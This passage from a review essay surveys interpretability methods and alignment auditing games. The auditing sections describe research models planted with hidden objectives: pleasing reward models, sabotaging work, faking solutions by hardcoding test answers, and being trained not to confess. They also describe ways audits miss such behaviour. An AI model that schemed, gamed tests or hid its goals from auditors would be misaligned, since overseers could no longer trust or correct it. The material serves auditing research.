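Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details useful to an auditor were replaced by ones that helped reconstruction more. Copying the text is one way to improve reconstruction without explaining anything. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, accounted for 64% of the variance. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbaliser the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens, it copied 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA, but its scores on most of the tests did not fall.

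One remedy is to reward true statements as well. Bazzani and Mossing first penalised false claims throughout training, which reduced false claims mainly by making the explanations vaguer. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, an ordinary NLA wrongly linked the event to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the penalised one described an academic event, probably at a university. Rewarding accuracy only in the last 50 steps worked better. Claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer, though the NLA got worse at naming concepts added by steering.

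### Tracing a sentence to the activation

With a probe or an SAE latent, researchers can calculate exactly how the output depends on the activation. A verbaliser is a full language model, so they can't easily tell which part of an activation produced a given sentence. The verbaliser might also infer things that the original model never did. For example, if an activation contains enough information about a text's style, the verbaliser could work out the text's age.

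Deleting claims from an explanation gives a rough check of whether they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that NLAs therefore fail both as a way of understanding models and as a safety tool. The claim about safety is too strong given the auditing results, because a lead can be useful before anyone knows whether it is right. The claim about understanding is harder to answer. NLAs were one of the three tools that did not improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments with edited prompts. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But in cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the explanations identified that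 part of the prompt as the cause only 0.6% of the time.

### Why reconstruction seems to have worked better than for SAEs

Optimising reconstruction seems to have produced more useful results for NLAs than for SAEs, plausibly because words have meanings before training starts. The verbaliser and the reconstructor are both language models, so writing "Russian" about an activation related to Russian easily passes on the information, whereas both would have to learn a private code. An SAE's latents start with no meaning, so any division of the activations that reconstructs them well is as good as any other. This would also explain the false warm start. Once both models had learned to communicate through false statements, reinforcement learning offered little reward for changing the code.

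The contrast with SAEs is also smaller than it looks. The NLA researchers compared barely trained verbalisers with finished ones, which explained about twice as much variance. SAE researchers mostly compared finished designs that differed by a few percentage points. Chanin's audit found that most SAE scores also rise during training. For both methods, large early gains in reconstruction came with better results on other measures, but later or smaller gains predicted those results poorly. The Opus 4.6 NLA explained the least variance of the three Claude NLAs but did best on four of the five tasks, although differences between the models could account for this.

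There is less evidence that reinforcement learning, as opposed to the warm start, made NLAs useful. In the auditing game, explanations generally mentioned the planted motive more often as training went on, and performance on the five tasks also improved. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalisers to answer questions about activations, the version with only a warm start sometimes beat those with reinforcement learning. The published win rates compare agents with a finished NLA to agents without one. Giving some agents a verbaliser with only the warm start would show how much of the improvement came from optimising reconstruction.

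## Models trained to score well on interpretability

In the work described so far, researchers kept the model fixed and improved the method that explains it. They can also raise an interpretability score by changing the model. Some train a new model under constraints that should make it easier to understand, and others fine-tune an existing model on the score itself.

### Transformers with very few weights

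In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so a neuron can read from every dimension of the activation and a concept can be spread over many dimensions. A model with few nonzero weights has too few connections for this, so training should favour keeping each concept in one place.

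After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They started with dense matrices and removed weights gradually, usually over the first half of training.

The interpretability score is the size of the smallest circuit that can do a task:

1. Take a simple task with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. There are 20 such tasks.
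2. Search for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. A node here is as small as one neuron or one dimension that a layer reads. Every node outside the set stays fixed at its average value over the training data.
3. Count the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.
4. Take the geometric mean over the tasks, so that halving a small circuit counts as much as halving a large one.

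The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same prediction loss on ordinary code. Deleting only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

With the total number of weights (including zeros) fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

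### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP computes two signals. One neuron is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to decide where to look. At the end of the string, it attends to the opening mark.
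3. The head copies the second signal from there to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the main components to the rest of the network, so the account is complete for the task but not for everything these components do.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold for nested lists. This suggests a weakness, because the same two open brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would close too few brackets after a long nested list, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close too many. Both predictions were right,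 and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Successful predictions on new inputs are much better evidence of understanding than a small edge count. But the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out components that have another 1,217 edges.

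### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the models did.

One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes. For the nonsense task, the search had apparently assembled a mechanism from parts that the model uses for other things.

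Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search used only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule also works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, but many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. These circuits used the wrong rule even though they met the target loss on the sentences used to find them.

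Hill-climbing caused part of the problem. Drori replaced deleted nodes with zeros, where Gao and colleagues had used averages, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Transformers also rescale their activations before each layer. If deleting nodes shrinks an activation to a fifth of its normal size, the rescaling makes the surviving nodes count five times as much. When Drori froze the scale at its normal value, the circuits became much larger. These circuits followed the right rule more often in a large model but less often in a small one, so freezing the scale is not enough to fix the problem.

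Drori concludes that the search algorithm is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training itself helps. Drori advises other researchers against optimising only circuit size and task loss.

### Other ways to measure the benefit

Counting edges also favours sparse models almost automatically, because they have fewer weights between the same number of nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers, which left circuits with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights. But when Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well, the pruned models' circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's. Zhang pruned these networks after training, so they had less opportunity to reorganise than OpenAI's models did. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, which suggests that sparse training can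 reduce node counts in a way that later pruning does not.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used a measure that nobody had trained these models to improve. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. The rule for one weight was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only at those tokens undid all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid none.

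A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75% of the damage, the remaining positions account for at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of the text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts only weights whose rule holds up reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
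| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models share an architecture. With the new text, the sparse model's rate was more than six times the dense model's, up from less than twice. This is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe, although most nonzero weights still have no passing rule. The rules predict when a weight matters but not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if zeros are included. That count is best ignored, since anyone could raise it by adding zeros.

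Scale remains the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues could not get past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, largely because graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. The researchers expect such models will never be as efficient as dense ones. The follow-up studies tested the claim in new ways but also used small models, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave larger ones to future work.

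### Faithfulness as a training requirement

A much larger model came from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a faithful attribution by two conditions that a training procedure can be designed to meet:

- **Agreement:** the attribution's scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, to within a stated error.
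- **Validity:** the interventions put the model into states that it met in training.

Deletion scores for images are invalid because the classifier was not trained on photographs with squares of noise in them. Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, avoids this problem because it learns by restoring hidden tokens. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, from none to all. Hiding a word to measure how much it mattered therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on.

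For agreement, the researchers placed a layer of named concepts just before the output. The logit of each possible next token is a sum:

logit = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + residual

Suppose the logit for "goal" is 4, of which "sports" contributes 2.5, "news" 0.5 and the residual 1. Removing "sports" will lower the logit to 1.5, as the attribution predicts, because the model computes the logit by adding these numbers.

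Exact agreement therefore results from the design, and it covers only the model's last step. The transformer underneath, which determines how active "sports" should be, remains as hard to understand as any other, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Hiding one word at a time can also miss words that provide the same evidence, such as "superb" and "excellent" in the same review.

Agreement and validity also do not guarantee that a concept's name is right. The "sports" variable might carry information about gender as well, and the arithmetic would still be exact. A model can also meet both requirements while the residual accounts for most of its prediction. Madsen and colleagues therefore further require that the concepts take part in the computation, that people can recognise them, and that they account for a minimum share of each prediction. Extra terms in the training loss reward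 the model for matching the concept labels and penalise it for relying on the residual.

The tests follow the same conditions. To test agreement, the researchers compare the change in a logit after an intervention with the change that the attribution predicts. They also measure how much of the prediction goes through the residual, and test whether human participants recognise the concepts from the evidence for them. The labels came from language models, which tagged 44 million passages. The researchers condensed the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to label the full corpus. In their quality checks, they counted a label as successful if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, a deliberately low bar.

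Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ in many other ways, so this is a rough guide to how much the concept layer reduces performance. A better comparison is between models trained with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The models with the layer did slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale.

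Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models scored better on the paper's interpretability metrics. The larger models, for example, predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. Since the training loss rewards both, this mostly shows that larger models meet the training objective better. The result is still useful, because the objective could have become harder to meet as models grew.

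### Training written reasoning towards one score

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text may not reflect how they reached the answer. Researchers have proposed several scores for how faithful this text is. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do well on one score and measured how the others changed. If the scores all measure the same thing, a gain on one should carry over to the others.

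They could train on five scores:

| Score | Change | Faithful reasoning should mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes |
| Added mistake | Insert an error and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
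| Unlearning | Train the model to forget what one step relies on | The answer changes |

The first four scores depend on how far the probability of the original answer moves when the text is altered. Unlearning alters the model's weights, and its score is the share of steps for which the answer changes. A sixth score, used only for evaluation, compares the words of the question that influenced the reasoning with those that influenced the answer.

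For each question, a model wrote 40 pieces of reasoning, and the researchers picked the best and the worst according to one score. They then trained the model either to imitate the best or to prefer it to the worst. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic). The transfer from score *i* to score *j* is:

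δ(*i*, *j*) = score on *j* after training on *i* − score on *j* before training

For example, Qwen2.5-7B's unlearning score on OpenBookQA rose from 0.136 to 0.179 after the model learned to imitate reasoning that scored well on early answering, so δ is 0.043. The next table gives the average δ on OpenBookQA over the three models and two kinds of training.

| Trained on | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler | Paraphrase | Unlearning |
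|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.029 | −0.004 | 0.020 | −0.002 | 0.033 |
| Added mistake | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.013 | −0.019 | 0.010 |
| Filler | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.018 | −0.003 | 0.040 |
| Paraphrase | 0.023 | −0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| Unlearning | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.020 | −0.019 | 0.048 |

The early answering and filler scores improved whatever the training target was. Training on filler raised the filler score slightly less than training on three of the other targets did. Some of the gain may be a general improvement from practice at answering these questions, since accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run and Sun and colleagues measure transfer against the original model. Comparing against a model trained on randomly chosen reasoning would show how much.

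Paraphrase scores, by contrast, fell in all six OpenBookQA runs that trained on added mistakes, and in 8 of 12 across both datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two scores conflict, because the added-mistakes score rewards a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning and the paraphrase score rewards it for ignoring them. The conflict was clearer when the researchers added together the weight changes from training Llama-3.1 on early answering and on filler. The model's early-answering score on OpenBookQA rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and its filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, but its paraphrase score, which is best at zero, worsened from −0.022 to −0.040.

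Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the most reliable target, but their counts support this only weakly. Training on unlearning improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training on a text-based score improved unlearning in 40 of 48 (83%). The first figure excludes one LogiQA run in which four of the five text-based scores fell; including it gives 48 of 60 (80%). Unlearning also takes about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for filler. On OpenBookQA, training on filler improved unlearning 83% as much as training on unlearning itself did.

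The researchers also read the examples whose scores had risen most. In eight cases where only the added-mistake score had risen sharply, the model had mainly cut redundant text. A mistake probably affects the answer more when nothing else in the text repeats the correct point, so cutting text can raise this score without changing how the model reaches its answer. In another case, the model had argued for dry brake pads but then chosen wet ones as the best way to stop a car. After training, it gave the same wrong answer but supported it with the false claim that water increases friction. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

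### Lessons for ordinary models

One objection to this work is that understanding a model built to be understood reveals little about ordinary models. The objection applies least to Steerling-8B, which is meant to be used in its own right and can be judged by whether its explanations are correct. It is more serious for weight-sparse transformers, which are too inefficient to replace dense models and may solve problems differently because the sparsity constraint rules out the usual solutions.

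Gao and colleagues reply that sparse models can supply hypotheses about dense ones. They propose building a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, and looking for patterns that recur in dense models. Their best example so far is the failure on long lists, which they found by studying a sparse circuit and then observed in dense models. This doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, because any mechanism that averages over the text would have the same weakness. They also found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, but this could happen for different reasons in each.

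In a more direct test, researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and added it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. If the method works more widely, researchers could train a sparse counterpart for one important behaviour, such as deception, without explaining the whole model.

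Such models may also be less necessary than they seem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents. If so, researchers could trace circuits without retraining anything.

Sparse models could also provide known circuits for testing interpretability methods. Unlike the circuits in networks compiled from programs, the quotation-mark circuit arose in training. It is small enough to check by hand, so a method that ranks edges ought to put the circuit's nine edges near the top. Drori's results mean that researchers should first confirm such a circuit with stricter tests than the search that found it. Otherwise, a method could score badly because the reference circuit is wrong.

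## Auditing games: finding planted behaviour as a measure of progress

In an auditing game, researchers know what they planted in a model, so they can count how often investigators find it. Some of them want this success rate to become the standard measure of progress in auditing, so that researchers compete to raise it.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Most later work builds on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective, and three found the objective.

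Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested NLAs on the same model, whose objective is to please reward models. Marks and colleagues planted this objective in two stages:

1. They trained the model on fictional documents that attributed 52 preferences to all reward models, including harmful ones such as disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing why.

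If the model also acts on the other five preferences, which it has only read about, it has probably learned the general objective and not just 47 separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the procedure with an open model, Llama 3.3, and found that training it on most of the preferences also made it act more often on the five they had held out.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the original game depended heavily on access to the training data. Marks and colleagues also took the model out of its role as an assistant. It revealed something about the reward-model preferences in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an assistant's odd behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that both techniques almost always failed on the Llama version. The two models had the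 same planted objective, so a tool's success can depend on details of training that have little to do with what an auditor is looking for.

### Agents that can play again

Expert auditors are scarce, and they cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which researchers can restart from the same state as often as they like. To test a tool, researchers compare how often agents find the planted behaviour with and without it.

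A single agent won the original game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. They concluded that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning.

The contribution of interpretability was less clear than this suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the 2025 agents won with an SAE trained on the model's own data, including the fictional documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The successful SAE may have been a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents.

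Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again in 2026 with a different agent. SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help either, but NLAs helped agents that had no access to the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents won more often when they could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the fictional documents, than when they could search all the training data. Agents with access to all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly looked there, so this result concerns the agents more than the tools. The researchers also changed the grading, because the 2025 grader had given too little credit to agents that proved their case from the model's internals, so the win rates from the two years are not comparable.

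### AuditBench

A single test model cannot show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test models from Llama 3.3. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising the work of Anthropic researchers but treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or fictional documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which makes four versions of each behaviour.

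The test works as follows:

1. An agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, chats with the target model. It may also have one extra tool.
2. After writing 25,000 tokens, it names ten behaviours that the target might have.
3. A language model judges whether any of the ten matches the planted behaviour.
4. The researchers repeat this 16 times for each target and tool, or 896 times per tool.

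Ten guesses make the score generous, since an agent can put common suspicions such as flattery on every list.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
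| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results. Without the helper, none of the three prompting tools improved on ordinary chat.

The interpretability tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer as if it were the model's final prediction) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. With models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training, success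 rates were 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with interpretability tools than with chat alone, but each of these groups has only 14 models, so drops this small could be due to chance.

Some of the gain may come from tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training, and included those models in the published results. One of the 12 is their main example of an SAE helping. This model argues against AI regulation when someone brings up specific legislation, and agents with chat alone identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Agents with an SAE saw latents about AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in 8 runs. Agents succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and with two of the prompting tools they succeeded in 15 runs each.

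The best tools on AuditBench don't look inside the model. The increase from 35.5% to 58.0% came from trying more varied prompts, which is useful for auditing but doesn't show how the model produces the behaviour. Prompting isn't always enough, though. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models with access only to their outputs.

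### Evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one version, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output pointed to it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to raise the agents' success rate.

The agents sometimes didn't use the tools available to them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.

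Other tools distracted the agents. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to misbehaviour it did not have, and agents then followed false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. They identified a habit of deferring to users more often (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone) but a strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 runs, compared with 60).

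Agents also struggled to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. An SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

A low success rate is hard to interpret because the tool may be poor or the agent may be using it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how researchers package a tool matters as much as the underlying technique. They suggest this may change as agents become more capable, in which case the ranking of tools could change even if the tools stay the same.

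A test closer to a real audit had a similar problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They prepared five models and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage from auditors. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours.

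The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. The human found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages less useful. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the harmless models had behaved as well as released ones, the scores alone would have revealed every saboteur.

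### A job description for auditing researchers

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that repeatable auditing games could give alignment research a measurable goal, as other branches of machine learning already have. People who design model architectures try to lower prediction loss, and those who design reinforcement learning algorithms try to raise reward, but alignment researchers find it much harder to say what they are trying to achieve. Marks proposes that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that make auditing agents more successful on a standard set of tests.

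Marks's example is model diffing, which compares two versions of a model. Researchers usually judge a diffing method by whether its results seem to track real differences. Marks proposes giving the method to an agent and measuring whether the agent more often discovers, for instance, that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave in other ways.

Marks lists four costs of working without such a metric:

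- Newcomers don't know what to work on, which makes it hard for the field to grow.
- Nobody can tell which lines of research are paying off, so people argue about it instead.
- A few prominent researchers set the direction, and they may be wrong.
- Researchers can't easily tell whether their own project is going well, and by default learn this only from how others receive the finished paper.

Marks claims only that agents' success is the right kind of progress metric, and he sets several conditions for relying on it. When he wrote the post in August 2025, there was only one good test model for open-ended audits, and Anthropic had used it both to develop its agents and to test them. He asks for many more test models, including some with problems that arose naturally, and for open software that lets researchers compare tools on equal terms. The tests would also have to change as AI systems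 change.

A researcher who knows what the test models are hiding could also unintentionally raise the success rate by putting a slight hint in the agent's instructions. A hint could have this effect because most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, and checking it is fairly easy. AuditBench has since provided many more models and public code, but its problems are all planted, and its results include models used for tuning.

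### Ngo's objection and Marks's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Marks's post that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argues that large scientific advances introduce new concepts that change which questions are worth asking. For example, predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as thinking of the theory. If physicists had settled on a fixed set of metrics after Galileo, Ngo argues, they would have lost most of the later progress, because they could not have known which numbers to raise.

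Ngo thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray, and he expects any metric for alignment to be a bad proxy. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, rather than optimise a proxy that someone else designed.

Ngo thinks judging research is a scientist's central skill. Good researchers can assess their own work, and they get constant feedback from their experiments whatever their peers think. He therefore regards the problems Marks lists as normal in a productive science. In his view, newcomers should be unsure what to work on when a field is confusing, and researchers who disagree about the best approach should each pursue their own.

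Marks replied that he was defending one metric, the win rate of auditing agents, which he had thought about at length, and not metrics in general. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but he wanted to discuss whether this one is good, which Ngo had not addressed. He also thought that Ngo's historical argument would count against proposing any concrete problem, whether or not success is measured with a number.

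He defends concrete problems by arguing that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

Marks has a good answer to the point about new concepts, because a win rate doesn't depend on features, circuits or any other current idea being correct. Auditors could use a tool built on an entirely new theory in the same game. By contrast, reconstruction error at a given sparsity is only useful for comparing SAEs with each other. The game does require that an auditor can state a model's problem in a sentence, and better theories might change that too.

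The AuditBench results partly support Ngo's worry about direction. A researcher guided by them would stop studying activations and work on generating prompts. That may be the right choice for someone who wants to catch misbehaving models today, but it wouldn't help explain how models work. The win rate is therefore a more reasonable target for auditing than for interpretability as a whole.

### Doing without a trusted score

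Hill-climbing also helps machine learning researchers catch their mistakes. They can try ideas quickly and on weak evidence, because a bad idea usually fails to improve accuracy and they drop it. Interpretability has no equally trusted measure of whether an explanation is right, so researchers who work the same way lack this safeguard. The risk is visible in neuroscience, where researchers applied the field's standard methods to a simple microprocessor whose design is fully known and got plausible accounts that missed how the chip works.

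Auditing games supply part of the missing ground truth. Researchers know which behaviour they planted, but not how training implemented it inside the network.

Some evidence is persuasive without a score, because the pattern is too specific to be a likely coincidence. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found an SAE latent in their Llama model that is active when the model adds a country's population in brackets, writes unnecessary decimals, recommends films or encourages people to vote. It is also active on the fictional documents about reward models. These habits have little in common except that the documents list them, so the model seems to have connected them.

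Evidence like this needs its own checks. The latent also responds to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew the model's objective when they picked the latent from the 20 most active ones, so they don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know the objective.

### Planted and natural behaviour

A tool that finds planted behaviours may not work on natural ones. The three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, described in the opening section, had helped in auditing games but did not improve predictions about behaviour that nobody had planted. This held for two target models and three families of predicting models, even after many attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

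The agents were predicting the causes of a behaviour they had already seen, whereas an audit involves searching for a hidden one. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones may be easier to recognise in activations. Karvonen and colleagues still think these tools could be valuable for audits. But their results mean that a tool's success in an auditing game is not enough reason to expect it to succeed on natural behaviour.

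Planting behaviours may make them easier to find. Training on one narrow topic leaves traces throughout a model's activations. Researchers can often tell what the training data was about by comparing activations before and after training, even if they look only at the first few tokens of random text. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely.

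Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Marks's post that prompting is unusually effective against today's models because they are unreliable at concealing things. He doesn't expect it to work on the systems that worry him most. If he is right, AuditBench overstates the value of prompting. The results for its hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, partly fit his argument. The advantage of the prompting tools mostly disappeared on these models, but no tool, including the interpretability tools, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

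Marks also worries about relying entirely on planted behaviours. He suggests testing agents on released models with known faults, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes cheated on coding tasks, or the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. But nobody has a complete list of these models' problems, so researchers can check whether an agent's findings are real but not how much it missed. Faults that users discovered after release could serve as a partial list.

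Newer agents may also have learned about these faults in training. For the original game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that describes the game.

### Results near 0% or 100%

Fabien Roger, who also works on auditing, argued in reply to Marks that a method will often find a given planted behaviour either almost always or almost never. An average success rate of 36% across 14 behaviours could mean that agents find each one about a third of the time, or that they always find five and never find the other nine. In the second case, the average mostly reflects which behaviours the researchers chose to include.

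AuditBench partly supports this. With chat alone, agents identified the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but almost never identified the praise for Anthropic researchers. When they also had the tool that writes user messages, with a helper model, they identified the praise in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training. Other results fall in between, such as success in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE.

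Roger concludes that small gains matter much less than finding a tool that obviously works where others fail. He expects progress to come from separate techniques for separate kinds of problem, not from many small improvements that add up, as in ordinary machine learning. He therefore thinks most of the value is in building good test models, with auditing agents mainly serving as a final check. Marks agrees that the test models are the hard part, but takes intermediate success rates more seriously. He considers the agents essential because they let a single researcher measure progress several times during a project.

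Good test models take a lot of work to build. Marks estimates that the original took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that he could now build a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. The original also has faults that a replacement should avoid. Its unusual training left it less coherent than a model a company would release, and some of its training documents state its objective almost outright, so an auditor who finds one learns most of the answer.

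## What engineers can contribute and how to choose a target

Building test models is one of several jobs in interpretability that need engineering skill more than a new theory of neural networks. Engineers can also reduce the compute a method needs, package it for others to use, build stronger baselines to compare new methods against, or put a method into a product. Most of this work involves improving a metric, so the choice of metric matters a great deal.

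### Cheaper methods, shared tools, baselines and test sets

Faster methods let people run experiments that used to take too much compute. Edge attribution patching, for example, makes circuit searches practical on larger models. These methods are less accurate, so anyone who speeds up a method should check its results against the slow version's on a few cases.

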